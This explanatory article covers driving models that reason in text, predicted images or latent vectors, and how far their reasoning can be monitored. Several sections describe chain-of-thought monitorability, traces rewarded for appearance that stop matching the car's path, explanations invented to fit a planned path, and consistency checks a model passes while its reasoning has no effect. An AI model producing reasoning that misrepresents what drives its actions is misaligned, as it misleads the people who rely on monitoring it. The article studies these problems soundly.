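# Driving models that reason in predicted images or latent states instead of text, and what can still be monitored

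## How a driving model reasons before it acts, and why anyone reads the reasoning

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns camera images into a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. Conventional self-driving software divides that job among separate programs, which detect objects, forecast how they will move and plan a way around them. An end-to-end model learns the whole job from recorded drives. Many recent ones are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Their builders start from a vision-language model, a network that can already describe pictures and answer questions about them, and add an output for driving actions.

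Because such a model can produce language, it can write out intermediate steps before it produces a path. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought (CoT). When the steps are in words, they form a text trace, which people can read to see which vehicle the model singled out and what it proposed to do about it. Some newer systems instead predict a future camera image or a map of occupied space, and others compute a few vectors of numbers that have no built-in meaning for a human reader. Their developers report better accuracy or shorter delays. How much a person or a monitoring program can still learn from the intermediate steps depends on how these models run.

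### One planning cycle

In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced the code of Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA that NVIDIA has released openly, from input to output. At the start of each cycle, the model receives sixteen images (the four latest frames from each of four cameras), a short written instruction, and the car's own positions over the previous 1.6 seconds.

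Software cuts each image into small square patches, and a vision encoder turns the patches into tokens, the units a language model takes as input. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. NVIDIA's paper on the model, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), gives 160 tokens for an image of 448 by 280 pixels, so sixteen images come to 2,560 tokens.

The language model then processes the whole input in a single pass, called the prefill. Each of its 36 layers stores intermediate results for every token in a working memory (the key-value cache) so that later steps don't have to recompute them. Next, the model reasons by generating one token at a time, appending each to the sequence, until it produces a stop token. Jeon and colleagues saw between 11 and 20 reasoning tokens, about one sentence.

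Another network, the action decoder, generates the path. It starts with 64 random pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second, and corrects them over ten rounds. Equations of motion then convert the corrected values into positions for the next 6.4 seconds.

In every round, the action decoder draws on a cache that holds both image and reasoning tokens, so the architecture does not force the decoder to rely on the reasoning when it produces a path.

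### Four ways to fill the middle

Suppose the car is following a lorry at 60 km/h. A van in the lane to the left has pulled level with the gap between them and is drifting toward the lane line.

A model with no intermediate reasoning goes straight from the input tokens to a path. An onlooker can tell from the path that the car will brake, but not whether the van, the lorry or a shadow on the road was the cause. Some of these models learned from language but no longer use it. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes Orion-Lite, a vision-only network that produces no readable reasoning. It learned from a teacher model about seventy times its size and outscored that teacher on a simulated driving benchmark.

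Alpamayo, which reasons in text, might generate "Slow down to yield to the silver van cutting in from the left." NVIDIA's labelling scheme for the model's training data includes vehicles that cut in among those the car should yield to.

FSDrive reasons by generating a predicted camera image, which here would show the van partly in the lane a moment later. Other models predict an occupancy grid, which divides space into cells and marks each as filled or free. In this case, the cells in front of the car would become filled. Both outputs show where the van is predicted to be, which the sentence leaves out.

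In the last form, the reasoning is latent. LCDrive, for instance, computes vectors that represent candidate actions and their outcomes, so the van's manoeuvre would appear, if at all, as a pattern of numbers that somebody would have to decode.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from NVIDIA by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sorts 130 methods along similar lines into four families: language-based, visual-spatial, latent-dynamic and externalized. The externalized family covers retrieved past cases, traffic rules, calls to software tools and messages between vehicles. The visual-spatial family includes predicted futures as well as boxes and crops around objects in the present image. The survey excludes models without any intermediate step. Language-based methods are still the most numerous. Tang and colleagues rate them the easiest to inspect but the weakest on geometry. In their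 example, a rubbish bin and a stalled car are described in very different words, but a self-driving vehicle has to steer around both.

### Why a sentence takes so long

During prefill, every token is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them in parallel. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to run the entire network once per token, fetching the model's weights from memory each time.

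Generating a token takes much longer than processing an input token. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5, the successor model, on a workstation graphics card. Prefill, the step that processes the input, took 165 milliseconds for several thousand tokens, or well under a tenth of a millisecond each. Generating about 16 reasoning tokens took 272 milliseconds, or about 17 milliseconds each. The full cycle took 717 milliseconds.

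To estimate how far a car travels while the model reasons, assume that image encoding and prefill together take 100 milliseconds for 3,000 tokens, producing the path takes another 50, and each generated token takes 15 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, the car covers 16.7 metres a second.

| Generated one by one before the path | Time until the new path | Distance covered meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 ms | 2.5 m |
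| 6 latent vectors | 240 ms | 4.0 m |
| A 20-token sentence | 450 ms | 7.5 m |
| A 100-token explanation | 1,650 ms | 27.5 m |
| A coarse image of 200 tokens | 3,150 ms | 52.5 m |

If the 200 extra tokens were processed with the rest of the input during prefill, they would add about 7 milliseconds instead of 3,000. The delay therefore comes from sequential generation, and the form of the reasoning affects latency mainly through the number of sequential steps it needs. A latent chain is fast if it is short or if the model can process it in parallel. A long chain that the model generates one vector at a time would also be slow.

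Measured timings vary widely. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 70 milliseconds for 40 reasoning tokens and 99 milliseconds for the whole cycle, compared with 29 milliseconds without reasoning. Jeon and colleagues, using a compact desktop machine, measured about ten tokens a second and a cycle of around four seconds. The time per token differs more than fiftyfold between the two, which is a reason to distrust any comparison of delays across papers.

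According to Guo and Su, a control loop needs to run in 20 to 100 milliseconds, but a typical vision-language model takes 500 to 2,000 on in-car hardware. Engineers can work around this by letting a fast planner drive and calling the language model only in hard scenes. One system in Guo and Su's survey calls it in about 15% of scenarios. Engineers can also speed up the text generation. In FlashDrive, a small draft network proposes eight tokens at once and the main model checks them in one pass, accepting 5.6 on average. Together with some lower-level software changes, this cut the reasoning time from 272 to 58 milliseconds. Delay is still a reason to avoid long text traces, but it is a weaker reason to avoid a single short sentence than the older timings suggest.

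### Who reads the trace

Developers are the most obvious readers. If the car clips the van in a test, a developer wants to know whether the model missed the van, misjudged its speed, or generated a sensible plan but then produced a path that didn't follow it, because each fault needs a different fix. Developers can wait for an answer and rerun the model on the same images, so a slow tool that decodes latent vectors after the test may be enough for them.

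A crash investigator examines one drive, and perhaps only one second of it. The car must have saved the reasoning trace at the time, along with the images and the model version, because an explanation generated afterwards may be fluent and still describe a different computation from the one that steered the car.

An in-car monitor, a program that checks each plan before the car carries it out, has tens of milliseconds at best. It needs a claim it can test against other evidence, such as a van's predicted position, which it can compare with a radar reading. It also has to raise few false alarms, because braking hard for no reason on a fast road is dangerous. *Alpamayo-R1* lists such run-time cross-checks among the advantages of reasoning in text. Guo and Su add that a monitor can screen a model's narration only if the model exposes it.

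Passengers want a short, plain explanation of why the car is slowing. They don't need the geometry, but a reassuring sentence unrelated to what caused the braking would mislead them.

### Grounding, action-faithfulness and closed-loop safety

All of these readers rely on the trace being true in some sense, and Tang and colleagues separate three properties that are easily confused. Grounding means that the intermediate step correctly reflects the scene, including its geometry, rules and motion. Action-faithfulness means that the action relies on that step. Closed-loop safety is a property of the whole system, and means that the car stays safe once its own actions, delays and errors affect what happens next.

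If a van really is cutting in, the sentence about the silver van is grounded. But if the path stays the same when that sentence is deleted or replaced with "the lane ahead is clear", the trace is not action-faithful, even though the car braked correctly. A trace can also be action-faithful but ungrounded, as when it describes a van that does not exist and the car brakes hard only because of that description. Even a trace with both properties won't prevent a crash if it arrives a second too late.

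There is evidence that text traces often lack action-faithfulness. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with and without various inputs. Removing the chain of thought changed planning scores little, while removing the written information about the car's own motion and route cut them sharply. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

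However, that experiment compares different trained models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that such a comparison cannot show whether a single fixed model's path depends on the reasoning it has just written. Testing that requires editing the reasoning while keeping the model and the scene the same.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which researchers inserted contradictory rationales into the same scene, one calling for emergency braking, another for a turn, and another for hard acceleration. The paths were nearly identical whenever the model also had camera images or its own motion history. Removing the rationale entirely also left the paths of both driving VLAs nearly unchanged.

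The insertion result alone would be ambiguous, because a model told to accelerate into stopped traffic arguably should ignore the instruction. Tang and colleagues warn that the test is meaningful only if the edit is plausible for the scene. The removal result is harder to explain away. Together, the two results are strong evidence that these particular models bypass their reasoning text when choosing how to drive, and the shared cache in Alpamayo's design shows how such a bypass can arise. They do not establish that text traces never affect a model's driving.

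One could run the same test on the other forms of reasoning by erasing the van from a predicted image, or altering the latent vectors, and checking whether the car still brakes. Tang and colleagues find that researchers have barely tested latent reasoning for grounding or faithfulness, because nobody can read its internal states directly.

### What the scores measure

Claims that one form of reasoning drives better than another rest mostly on a few metrics. L2 error is the straight-line distance, in metres, between the position the model planned for a given moment and the position in the recorded drive. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of those distances over the planned path:

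ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

If a path is off by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.3 metres after one, two and three seconds, its L2 error at three seconds is 1.3 metres and its ADE over those points is 0.7 metres. In a variant, minADE₆, the model submits six paths and only the best one counts, which is generous because a car can follow only one.

Papers also calculate L2 error in different ways. On nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes, one configuration of the MindDriver model has an average L2 error of 0.33 metres under one common protocol and 0.65 metres under another, according to tables that Tang and colleagues compiled.

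Collision rate is the share of planned paths that overlap another object. It depends on the outline assumed for the car, the time horizon and how the test projects other vehicles forward. PDMS, the NAVSIM benchmark's score, runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. It improves on L2 error by scoring a path on its consequences rather than its distance from the human driver's path. But the other traffic in NAVSIM does not react to the car, and a path can get a good total score despite doing poorly on one component.

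L2 error and ADE come from open-loop tests, which compare a plan with a recording without carrying it out. Suppose the human driver in the recording braked behind the van. A model that moves safely into an empty lane on the right scores badly because it ends up several metres from the recorded position. A model that stays within 30 centimetres of the human path scores well even if it clips the van's bumper. Open-loop tests also don't show how small errors accumulate, because each new frame puts the car back where the human had it. In a closed-loop test, the car continues from wherever its earlier plans took it.

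Another problem with nuScenes is that many models receive the car's current speed and motion as input. Guo and Su report sustained criticism that this leaks part of the answer. On a quiet road, a model can make a good guess by continuing the car's current motion, even if it doesn't understand the scene.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give conflicting results, as they did in FlashDrive. Speeding up Alpamayo 1.5 worsened its minADE₆ from 0.767 to 0.844 metres, although the error of a single path improved. In AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator, the faster version collided less often (a rate of 0.15, down from 0.19) and left the road less often (0.32, down from 0.41), but its wrong-lane rate rose from 0.45 to 0.51. The test had 100 clips, so the change in collisions amounts to about four clips, too few to conclude that the faster model is safer. Other vehicles also don't always react to the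 car in closed-loop tests. In the AlpaSim runs that *Alpamayo-R1* reports, they replay their recorded movements, so they never brake to let the car through.

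## Alpamayo-R1: reasoning in text

How much a monitor loses when a driving model stops reasoning in words depends on how informative those words were. Alpamayo-R1 is a useful case because NVIDIA tried to make the model's written reasoning match its driving, and measured how often it did.

### What goes into a trace

Earlier driving datasets paired videos with written explanations, but *Alpamayo-R1* finds much of that text unsuitable for training. Some of it names no specific action ("be cautious") or cites causes irrelevant to the manoeuvre, such as sunny weather. Other explanations refer to events that had not yet happened when the driver acted, because the annotator had watched the whole clip.

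NVIDIA's alternative is the chain of causation, a short statement that ties a driving decision to the evidence for it. Annotators choose the decision from a fixed list with seven options for speed and eight for steering, and may pick at most one of each. The speed options include following the vehicle ahead and slowing for a bend. Annotators can cite anything in the scene as a cause, but only if it affected the decision, and they prefer the most immediate cause. If the car is third in a queue at a red light, for example, they would cite the stopped car in front rather than the light.

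Each sample covers the two seconds before a chosen moment and the six seconds after it. That moment usually falls half a second before the car begins to brake or steer. For a cut-in, like the van drifting out of the left lane, it is when the other vehicle first signals or leaves the centre of its lane. Annotators list possible causes from the first two seconds alone. They then watch the next six, pick the decision and write the trace. A second annotator checks each trace, and auditors re-examine 10% to 20% of them.

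Human labelling is slow, so vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 write most of the traces for the dataset's 700,000 video segments, and people verify about a tenth. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the labels on a set of 2,000 samples through true-or-false questions. Its grades matched those of human reviewers 92% of the time. In GPT-5's grading, the structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations.

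### Rewarding agreement between words and path

After learning to imitate these traces, the model still made up causes and contradicted itself. In one clip, it wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added a reinforcement learning stage. The model generates a group of answers for each scene, software gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

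The reward combines three scores. For the first, a large reasoning model compares the generated trace with the reference trace and grades it from 0 to 5 on both the behaviour and its causes. The second is based on the predicted path's distance from the human driver's path, any collision, and how jerky the predicted path is. The third measures whether the trace and the predicted path are consistent. Software translates the path into simple motions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended behaviour from the trace. This score is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't parse the trace.

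NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a version of the model with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Reasoning grade | Words match path | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

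When training rewarded only the reasoning grade, the explanations scored much higher with the grader but described the car's own path less often than before. This should worry anyone who plans to read the traces.

Adding the consistency reward repaired this, at least by the software's measure. But the software compares manoeuvres and ignores their causes. If the text says the car is slowing for a silver van and the car slows, the model earns the full consistency reward even if it braked because of the lorry ahead. The model can also earn the reward by generating a sentence that fits the path it would have produced anyway. In addition, this training stage uses paths that the language model generates as tokens. On the road, the separate action decoder produces the path, so the agreement has to carry over from one network to another.

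### How much the text helps

To measure the benefit of reasoning, NVIDIA fine-tuned copies of one base model on the same clips. One copy produced only a path, another named the manoeuvre first, and another wrote the full reasoning trace first. On difficult scenes, the error of the best of six paths over six seconds was 0.994 metres with no text, 0.928 with the manoeuvre named, and 0.868 with the full trace. Just over half of the improvement came from a label like "yield", without any explanation. With a larger model on ordinary scenes, the label accounted for about three quarters of the improvement (0.976, 0.927 and 0.908 metres).

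The closed-loop results are less solid than the headline figures suggest. The reported 35% drop in road departures and 25% drop in close encounters come from 75 difficult scenes in the AlpaSim simulator. Road departures fell from 17% to 11%, a difference of four or five scenes. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is less than one scene and well within the reported margins of error. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but only from 0.86 to 0.87 when NVIDIA excluded encounters from behind, where the car was not at fault. So the text-reasoning model probably stays on the road better, but these tests don't show that it avoids other vehicles better.

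Generating the reasoning text takes up most of each Alpamayo-R1 cycle. NVIDIA considers 100 milliseconds the usual real-time limit, and the model meets it only because the action decoder is fast. If the language model had generated the path token by token as well, the cycle would have taken 312 milliseconds. NVIDIA also tested the model in a vehicle, which drove through city streets without human intervention.

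Because the copies differed in training, the gain could come from learning to explain driving decisions rather than from writing explanations while driving. Tang and colleagues suggest that text may be most useful as a training aid, after which a model can drive with shorter text or none. Good simulator scores don't require a large reasoning model either. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters, trained in under a day on a single eight-GPU machine, outperformed the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim.

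### From Alpamayo 1 to Alpamayo 2 Edge

NVIDIA has released several successors. Version 1.5, from March 2026, added navigation guidance, support for different numbers of cameras, and the ability to answer users' questions, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1.5* model page. Alpamayo 2 Super followed, with 34 billion parameters and input from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* dates its weights to August 4, 2026. The model is too large to run in a car, and developers use it mainly to teach smaller models, label data and check other models' output.

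The extra size did little to improve driving accuracy. NVIDIA reports that the larger model had an error of 0.911 metres on difficult samples, against 0.916 for version 1.5, and an AlpaSim score of 1.50 against 1.37, with overlapping margins of error. On NVIDIA's own benchmark of driving reasoning, the larger model scored 0.433, up from 0.414 but below the 0.502 of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model.

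Alpamayo 2 Super can also draw boxes around the objects it mentions when it answers questions about a scene, which is a more useful change for anyone checking its reasoning. Its boxes score 0.71 for overlap with the reference boxes, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.17 for a general model of similar size. The boxes show a reviewer which of three vans "the van" refers to, and software can look for a radar return at the same spot.

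NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, the current in-car release, on November 10. The model has two billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to path on NVIDIA's in-car computer. Further training in closed-loop simulation improved its driving score there by 48.9%. On December 1, NVIDIA extended it to vehicles for farming, construction, mining and logistics.

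Alpamayo 2 Edge saves computing time in routine driving by writing a reasoning trace only when one is needed. If the model fails to detect a hazard, it may also skip the trace, which leaves a monitor with no text to read when a mistake is most likely.

NVIDIA also built AlpaJudge, a model that grades reasoning traces, and calibrated it against human judgement. NVIDIA uses it to evaluate traces, choose training examples and supply rewards. A good AlpaJudge score is therefore weaker evidence of a trace's quality when the model that produced the trace was trained on AlpaJudge's rewards.

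### Why anyone would monitor text

A car that can justify a swerve is easier to certify, audit and defend, as The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* puts it, and NVIDIA already uses the reasoning traces in its safety validation work. Neither point shows whether the justification has anything to do with why the car swerved.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues for monitoring language models by reading their reasoning. On a hard enough problem, a language model cannot do all the work in one pass through its layers. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a monitor that reads the same text sees part of the computation. Even when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, it may still tend to state its plans. The paper also warns that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor reasoning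 this way, for instance by rewarding reasoning for how it looks or by switching to models that reason in latent vectors.

The argument from necessity applies poorly to driving. On ordinary scenes with route information, the path-only copy of Alpamayo-R1 had an error only four centimetres larger than the copy that wrote full traces (0.834 metres against 0.794). The model can evidently work out what it needs for most driving in a single pass. The gap was about 13 centimetres in difficult scenes, so the text may help more there.

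A car's trace is also unlikely to reveal a hidden plan. Alpamayo's is about one sentence long and follows a set format, whereas a language model on a long task may write thousands of words, some of which reveal a plan to cheat. But developers of driving models mostly worry about ordinary mistakes, such as a misread sign, and one sentence can be enough to expose those.

The warning about rewarding reasoning for its appearance applies best here, because Alpamayo-R1 showed this problem. When the reasoning's grade was the only reward, the grade rose but the reasoning matched the path less well.

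Monitoring also assumes that a useful trace is a sound one. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), using arithmetic word problems in which software can check every step. They trained small language models on correct traces, then gave them problems that needed more steps than any in training. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of format and arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities, which a quick reader would miss.

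In another run, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in a tenth of the training sentences. The resulting model produced no valid traces, yet it solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, about the same as the model trained on clean data (58.0%). Text can evidently help a model without being a correct derivation, so Alpamayo-R1's better accuracy with text doesn't prove that the text is a sound account of the decision. These were tiny models doing synthetic arithmetic, so the percentages don't show how often a driving trace is wrong. The decline on unfamiliar problems is also a bad sign for driving, where a monitor matters most in rare situations.

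### Agreement without influence

Tests on driving models give more direct reasons for doubt. *More Than Meets the Eye?* found that planning scores barely changed without the chain of thought. It also found that, while planning, the models attended mostly to the written information about motion and route, and much less to their own reasoning. The paths also hardly changed in the deletion test in *CausalDriveBench*.

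NVIDIA's consistency score cannot detect whether the reasoning text affects the driving path. A model that generated a braking path and a sentence about braking separately from the same images would still score a perfect 1.0.

The weights of Alpamayo 1 are public, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can run the editing test that *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* calls for. The tester could replace "slow down to yield to the silver van" with "keep speed, the van is staying in its lane", recompute the cache for the new words, and run the action decoder again. Both runs need the same random starting values, because different values could change the path on their own. If the edit changes the path no more than a paraphrase does, the sentence had no real influence in that scene.

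A reasoning trace can be informative even if it doesn't influence the path. If the text and the path both depend on the model's reading of a road sign, a misread sign in the text is a clue that the path is wrong too. This only works when errors in the text and the path occur together. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, and it is probably less likely in unusual scenes.

### Labels written with the answer in view

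Part of the problem starts in the training data. ByteDance Seed's *UniUGP* (2025) describes a model that writes its reasoning, plans a path and generates a video of the future. To create reasoning labels, its developers gave a vision-language model the car's future path and prompts meant to "force" it to write an accurate chain of thought, then corrected the results by hand. If a driver turned left only because home was that way, the labelling model would still have to look for a reason in the image.

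(The video does not fill the gap. *UniUGP* generates it from the path that the planner has already produced, and developers can switch the video off without affecting the driving. It illustrates a decision and plays no part in making it.)

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, measured how seeing the future path affects the labelling model's explanations. Human raters found severe hallucinations in 50.0% of the explanations written with the path in view, and still in 29.0% of those written without it. In direct comparisons, they preferred the explanations written without it 60.5% of the time and those written with it 24.0%. In one case, the labelling model justified a turn with a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. The quality of the explanations dropped most in scenes where the cause was hard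 to identify. A driving model trained on such labels practises making up plausible reasons for a path, which makes its traces harder to trust.

Alpamayo-R1's labelling procedure is more careful than UniUGP's, since annotators list the possible causes before they see what happens next. But they write the final trace afterwards, and the automatic version also ranks the causes and drops the unimportant ones with access to what the car did. The procedure makes an invented sign less likely, but the labelling model can still pick whichever of several real objects best fits the outcome.

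Alpamayo 2 Super, which can label data for other models, also takes the car's future path as input by default. If no recording of that path exists, NVIDIA suggests having the model predict one and treating the prediction as the observed future, in which case the model writes an explanation of its own prediction.

Huang and colleagues propose showing the model possible paths only after it has written down a decision. The model first sees only the camera images, the car's past motion and a navigation instruction, and writes down its reasoning and decision. It then sees a set of possible paths, one of which is close to what the human driver did, and picks the one that best matches its decision. The wrong options come from a library of 8,192 typical paths and resemble the right one, so the model can't find the right one just by ruling out obviously wrong paths.

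The reward multiplies two scores. One is 1 for the right path and 0 for a wrong one. The other depends on how well the reasoning satisfies a checklist of facts about the scene, which a separate model prepares without seeing the human driver's path. A wrong choice earns nothing however good the reasoning, and a right choice with poor reasoning earns little. For a model with eight billion parameters, the results on 500 test scenes were:

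| Possible paths shown | Training reward | Correct path chosen | Faithfulness of reasoning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the scene | None | 28.1% | Not reported |
| After the decision | None | 56.6% | 0.431 |
| With the scene | Correct path | 61.1% | 0.428 |
| After the decision | Correct path | 76.4% | 0.442 |
| After the decision | Correct path and checklist | 77.9% | 0.658 |

Accuracy doubled before any training when the paths were shown later. Rewarding only the correct choice then added another 20 percentage points but barely changed the quality of the reasoning. The checklist greatly improved the reasoning, with hardly any change in accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed both the poor reasoning and its improvement. For a smaller but newer model, the checklist raised the faithfulness score only from 0.805 to 0.822, so the benefit depends heavily on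 the starting model.

Huang and colleagues got even higher faithfulness scores, up to 0.934, by training the eight-billion-parameter model to copy the answers of a much larger one. The larger model also did the grading, which may have inflated the scores, although its grades agreed well with human ones. The trained versions also scored lower than the original on general vision tests.

"Faithfulness" here mostly means that the reasoning fits the scene (grounding). The method does less to ensure that the action relies on the reasoning. The prompt in the second step includes an instruction to treat the earlier decision as binding, but the images are still in the input, and the model could choose a path from those. In the test, the model also picks from a list of paths, which is much easier than driving.

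### What a text monitor can catch

A text monitor works best on errors that can be named. If the trace gives a stop sign as the reason for stopping, but neither the map nor a separate sign detector shows one there, the model has misread the scene. The same is true if the trace describes a light as green and another detector classifies it as red. A monitor can also catch a wrong rule, as when the trace describes the car as having priority at a junction where it has to give way. Alpamayo-R1's fixed list of decisions helps because the monitor has only fifteen to recognize.

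Stated intentions can also be checked. The software that NVIDIA used to reward consistency could run in the car and flag any plan whose path contradicts its text. It would flag many plans, because text and path failed to match in 17% of cases even after the full training. NVIDIA measured this on clips chosen because they contain a driving decision, and some failures are sentences that the software could not parse, so the rate in everyday driving may be lower. It would still be more sensible to log single mismatches for developers and to act only when several occur in a row or another sensor also indicates a problem.

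Reasoning text is little help in judging distances. "Nudge right to avoid the construction barriers" fits both a path that clears the barriers by 60 centimetres and one that scrapes them. To tell these apart, a monitor has to compare the path with a measured map of the obstacles, which doesn't require the text.

Omissions from a trace are also hard to interpret. A trace should mention only what affected the decision, so if it leaves out a cyclist, the model may have treated the cyclist as irrelevant or may never have detected the cyclist.

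The hardest case for a text monitor is a reasoning trace that has no effect on the planned path. Suppose the model brakes because it is close to the lorry ahead, but its text gives the van on the left as the reason. Every check passes, because the van is real and the car slows as described. On another day, a van cuts in when there is no lorry ahead. The model again writes that it will slow down, but the planned path keeps the same speed. A consistency check would flag that plan, but only once the van was already moving across.

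## FSDrive: reasoning through a predicted camera image

A predicted image of the road can show distances that a text trace leaves out. *FutureSightDrive* (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FSDrive, which generates such an image before it plans a path. In its developers' illustration, a model that reasons "Pedestrian on the right, no vehicle ahead" drives into a collision, while a model that first predicts the next camera frame stays where it is.

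### Teaching a language model to draw

FSDrive builds on Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model with two billion parameters. Like other language models, Qwen2-VL writes by choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary, and FSDrive adds image codes to that vocabulary. The codes come from MoVQGAN, an image coder that replaces each small patch of an image with the number of the closest match in a set of learned patterns. The model can then generate a picture the way it generates a sentence, one token after another, and MoVQGAN can turn the resulting grid of numbers into pixels.

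Pre-training mixes questions about driving scenes with the prediction of future frames. Frame prediction needs no human labels, because the recording already contains what the camera saw next. Where nuScenes does provide labels, the model learns to draw in stages. It first generates an image of the lane lines, which show where a car can drive. Then it generates an image of three-dimensional boxes around the important objects, and last the full camera frame:

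P(Q_f | Q_l, Q_d) = P(q₁ | Q_l, Q_d) × P(q₂ | q₁, Q_l, Q_d) × … × P(q_n | q₁ … q_{n−1}, Q_l, Q_d)

Here Q_l and Q_d are the codes for the lane lines and the boxes, and q₁ to q_n are the codes of the full frame, Q_f. Each new code depends on the lane lines, the boxes and all the codes before it. Generating the road layout first is meant to make the model less likely to place a car on the pavement.

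Drawing in stages made the pictures more realistic, as measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Doubling the training images from about 100,000 to 200,000 cut FID from 16.2 to 12.7, and drawing in stages then cut it to 10.1. But FID measures general appearance. A van drawn realistically in the wrong lane would barely affect it, so a monitor can learn little about grounding from a good FID.

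Three images per plan would take too long to generate in a moving car. During fine-tuning, the developers therefore combine them into one: a future view from the front camera, with the lane lines in red and the boxes drawn on top. The model generates this frame and then the path:

P(W | I, Q, c) = P(w₁ | I, Q, c) × P(w₂ | w₁, I, Q, c) × … × P(w_n | w₁ … w_{n−1}, I, Q, c)

W is the path, made up of pieces w₁ to w_n. I stands for the current camera images, Q for the codes of the predicted frame, and c for two optional inputs, the navigation command and the car's own motion. Zeng and colleagues call this step inverse dynamics, which means working out the action that leads from the present scene to the next one.

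Every factor in the equation has both I and Q as inputs, but the path doesn't have to depend on Q. If the current images are enough to imitate the human driver, the model can learn probabilities that stay the same whatever the predicted frame contains. Alpamayo's shared cache allows the same kind of bypass. The predicted frame also adds no new evidence about the road, because the model generated it from inputs it already had. Any benefit must come from the extra computation or from arranging the same information so that the path is easier to work out.

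### Eight collisions in six thousand

Zeng and colleagues compared four versions of the model on the 6,019 validation samples of nuScenes, without giving them data on the car's own motion. The last column converts each collision rate into a number of samples.

| Reasoning before the path | Average L2 error | Collision rate | Samples with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 m | 0.58% | about 35 |
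| Text | 0.97 m | 0.53% | about 32 |
| Image and text | 0.98 m | 0.50% | about 30 |
| Predicted frame with lanes and boxes | 0.96 m | 0.40% | about 24 |

The L2 errors are nearly the same. The collision rates differ more, and FSDrive describes the drop from 0.58% to 0.40% as a 31% improvement. The difference in collision rate between reasoning in text and reasoning through the predicted frame amounts to about eight samples.

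If collisions were independent events, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two counts of this size by seven or eight. Testing both versions on the same samples reduces that uncertainty a little, but nuScenes samples from one drive are half a second apart, so a single badly handled encounter can count several times. The version with the predicted frame had the fewest collisions at one, two and three seconds, which is mildly encouraging. However, most of the collisions at three seconds remained, with a rate of 1.02% compared with 1.21% for the text version. The result is consistent with a small safety benefit from the frame, but it is too weak to show that pictures are a better medium for reasoning than words.

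The developers also measured the effect of pre-training alone. Without it, the model had an average L2 error of 1.22 metres and a collision rate of 0.67%. Full pre-training reduced these to 0.98 metres and 0.58%, with no frame generated at driving time. Learning to predict frames therefore accounted for 24 of the 26 centimetres of improvement in L2 error, and generating a frame while driving added only two. Generating the frame did account for two thirds of the reduction in collisions. The case for generating it in the car, where it could be monitored, therefore rests largely on a difference of a few collisions.

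Published summaries can make FSDrive look far more accurate than this. For example, the NVIDIA survey by Tang and colleagues lists an L2 error of 0.28 metres and a collision rate of 0.10%. Those figures are for a version that also receives the car's own motion, and they use a more lenient averaging rule. These two changes, not the form of the reasoning, explain the difference between 0.28 and 0.96 metres.

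### Does the path follow the picture?

One test is relevant to action-faithfulness. Zeng and colleagues gave the planning step a wrong navigation instruction. Without a predicted frame, the planned path went well off course and toward possible collisions. With one, the model made up for some of the error. They present this as FSDrive correcting its own plan by predicting what lies ahead.

The set-up doesn't quite support that reading, because the model had the correct instruction when it generated the frame and got the wrong one only when planning. On the road, a wrong instruction would affect both steps, and the frame might then show the view from the wrong turn.

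The test is more useful as evidence that the predicted frame affects the path. The planner could get information about the correct instruction only from that frame and the current images, and the version without a frame had the current images too. If the path improved, some of that information probably came through the frame. But the developers showed only a few scenes that they had selected, and gave no count of how often the correction worked or failed.

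A stronger test would leave the inputs alone and change the predicted frame. The closest published examples come from robotics, where world action models predict future video along with a robot's movements. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, ran such a test at Samsung on simulated household tasks. They used two robot policies whose movements can draw on the predicted video. They mixed random noise into the predicted frames, up to half strength, in one set of runs and swapped the order of the two future frames in another. They left the current frame unchanged in both.

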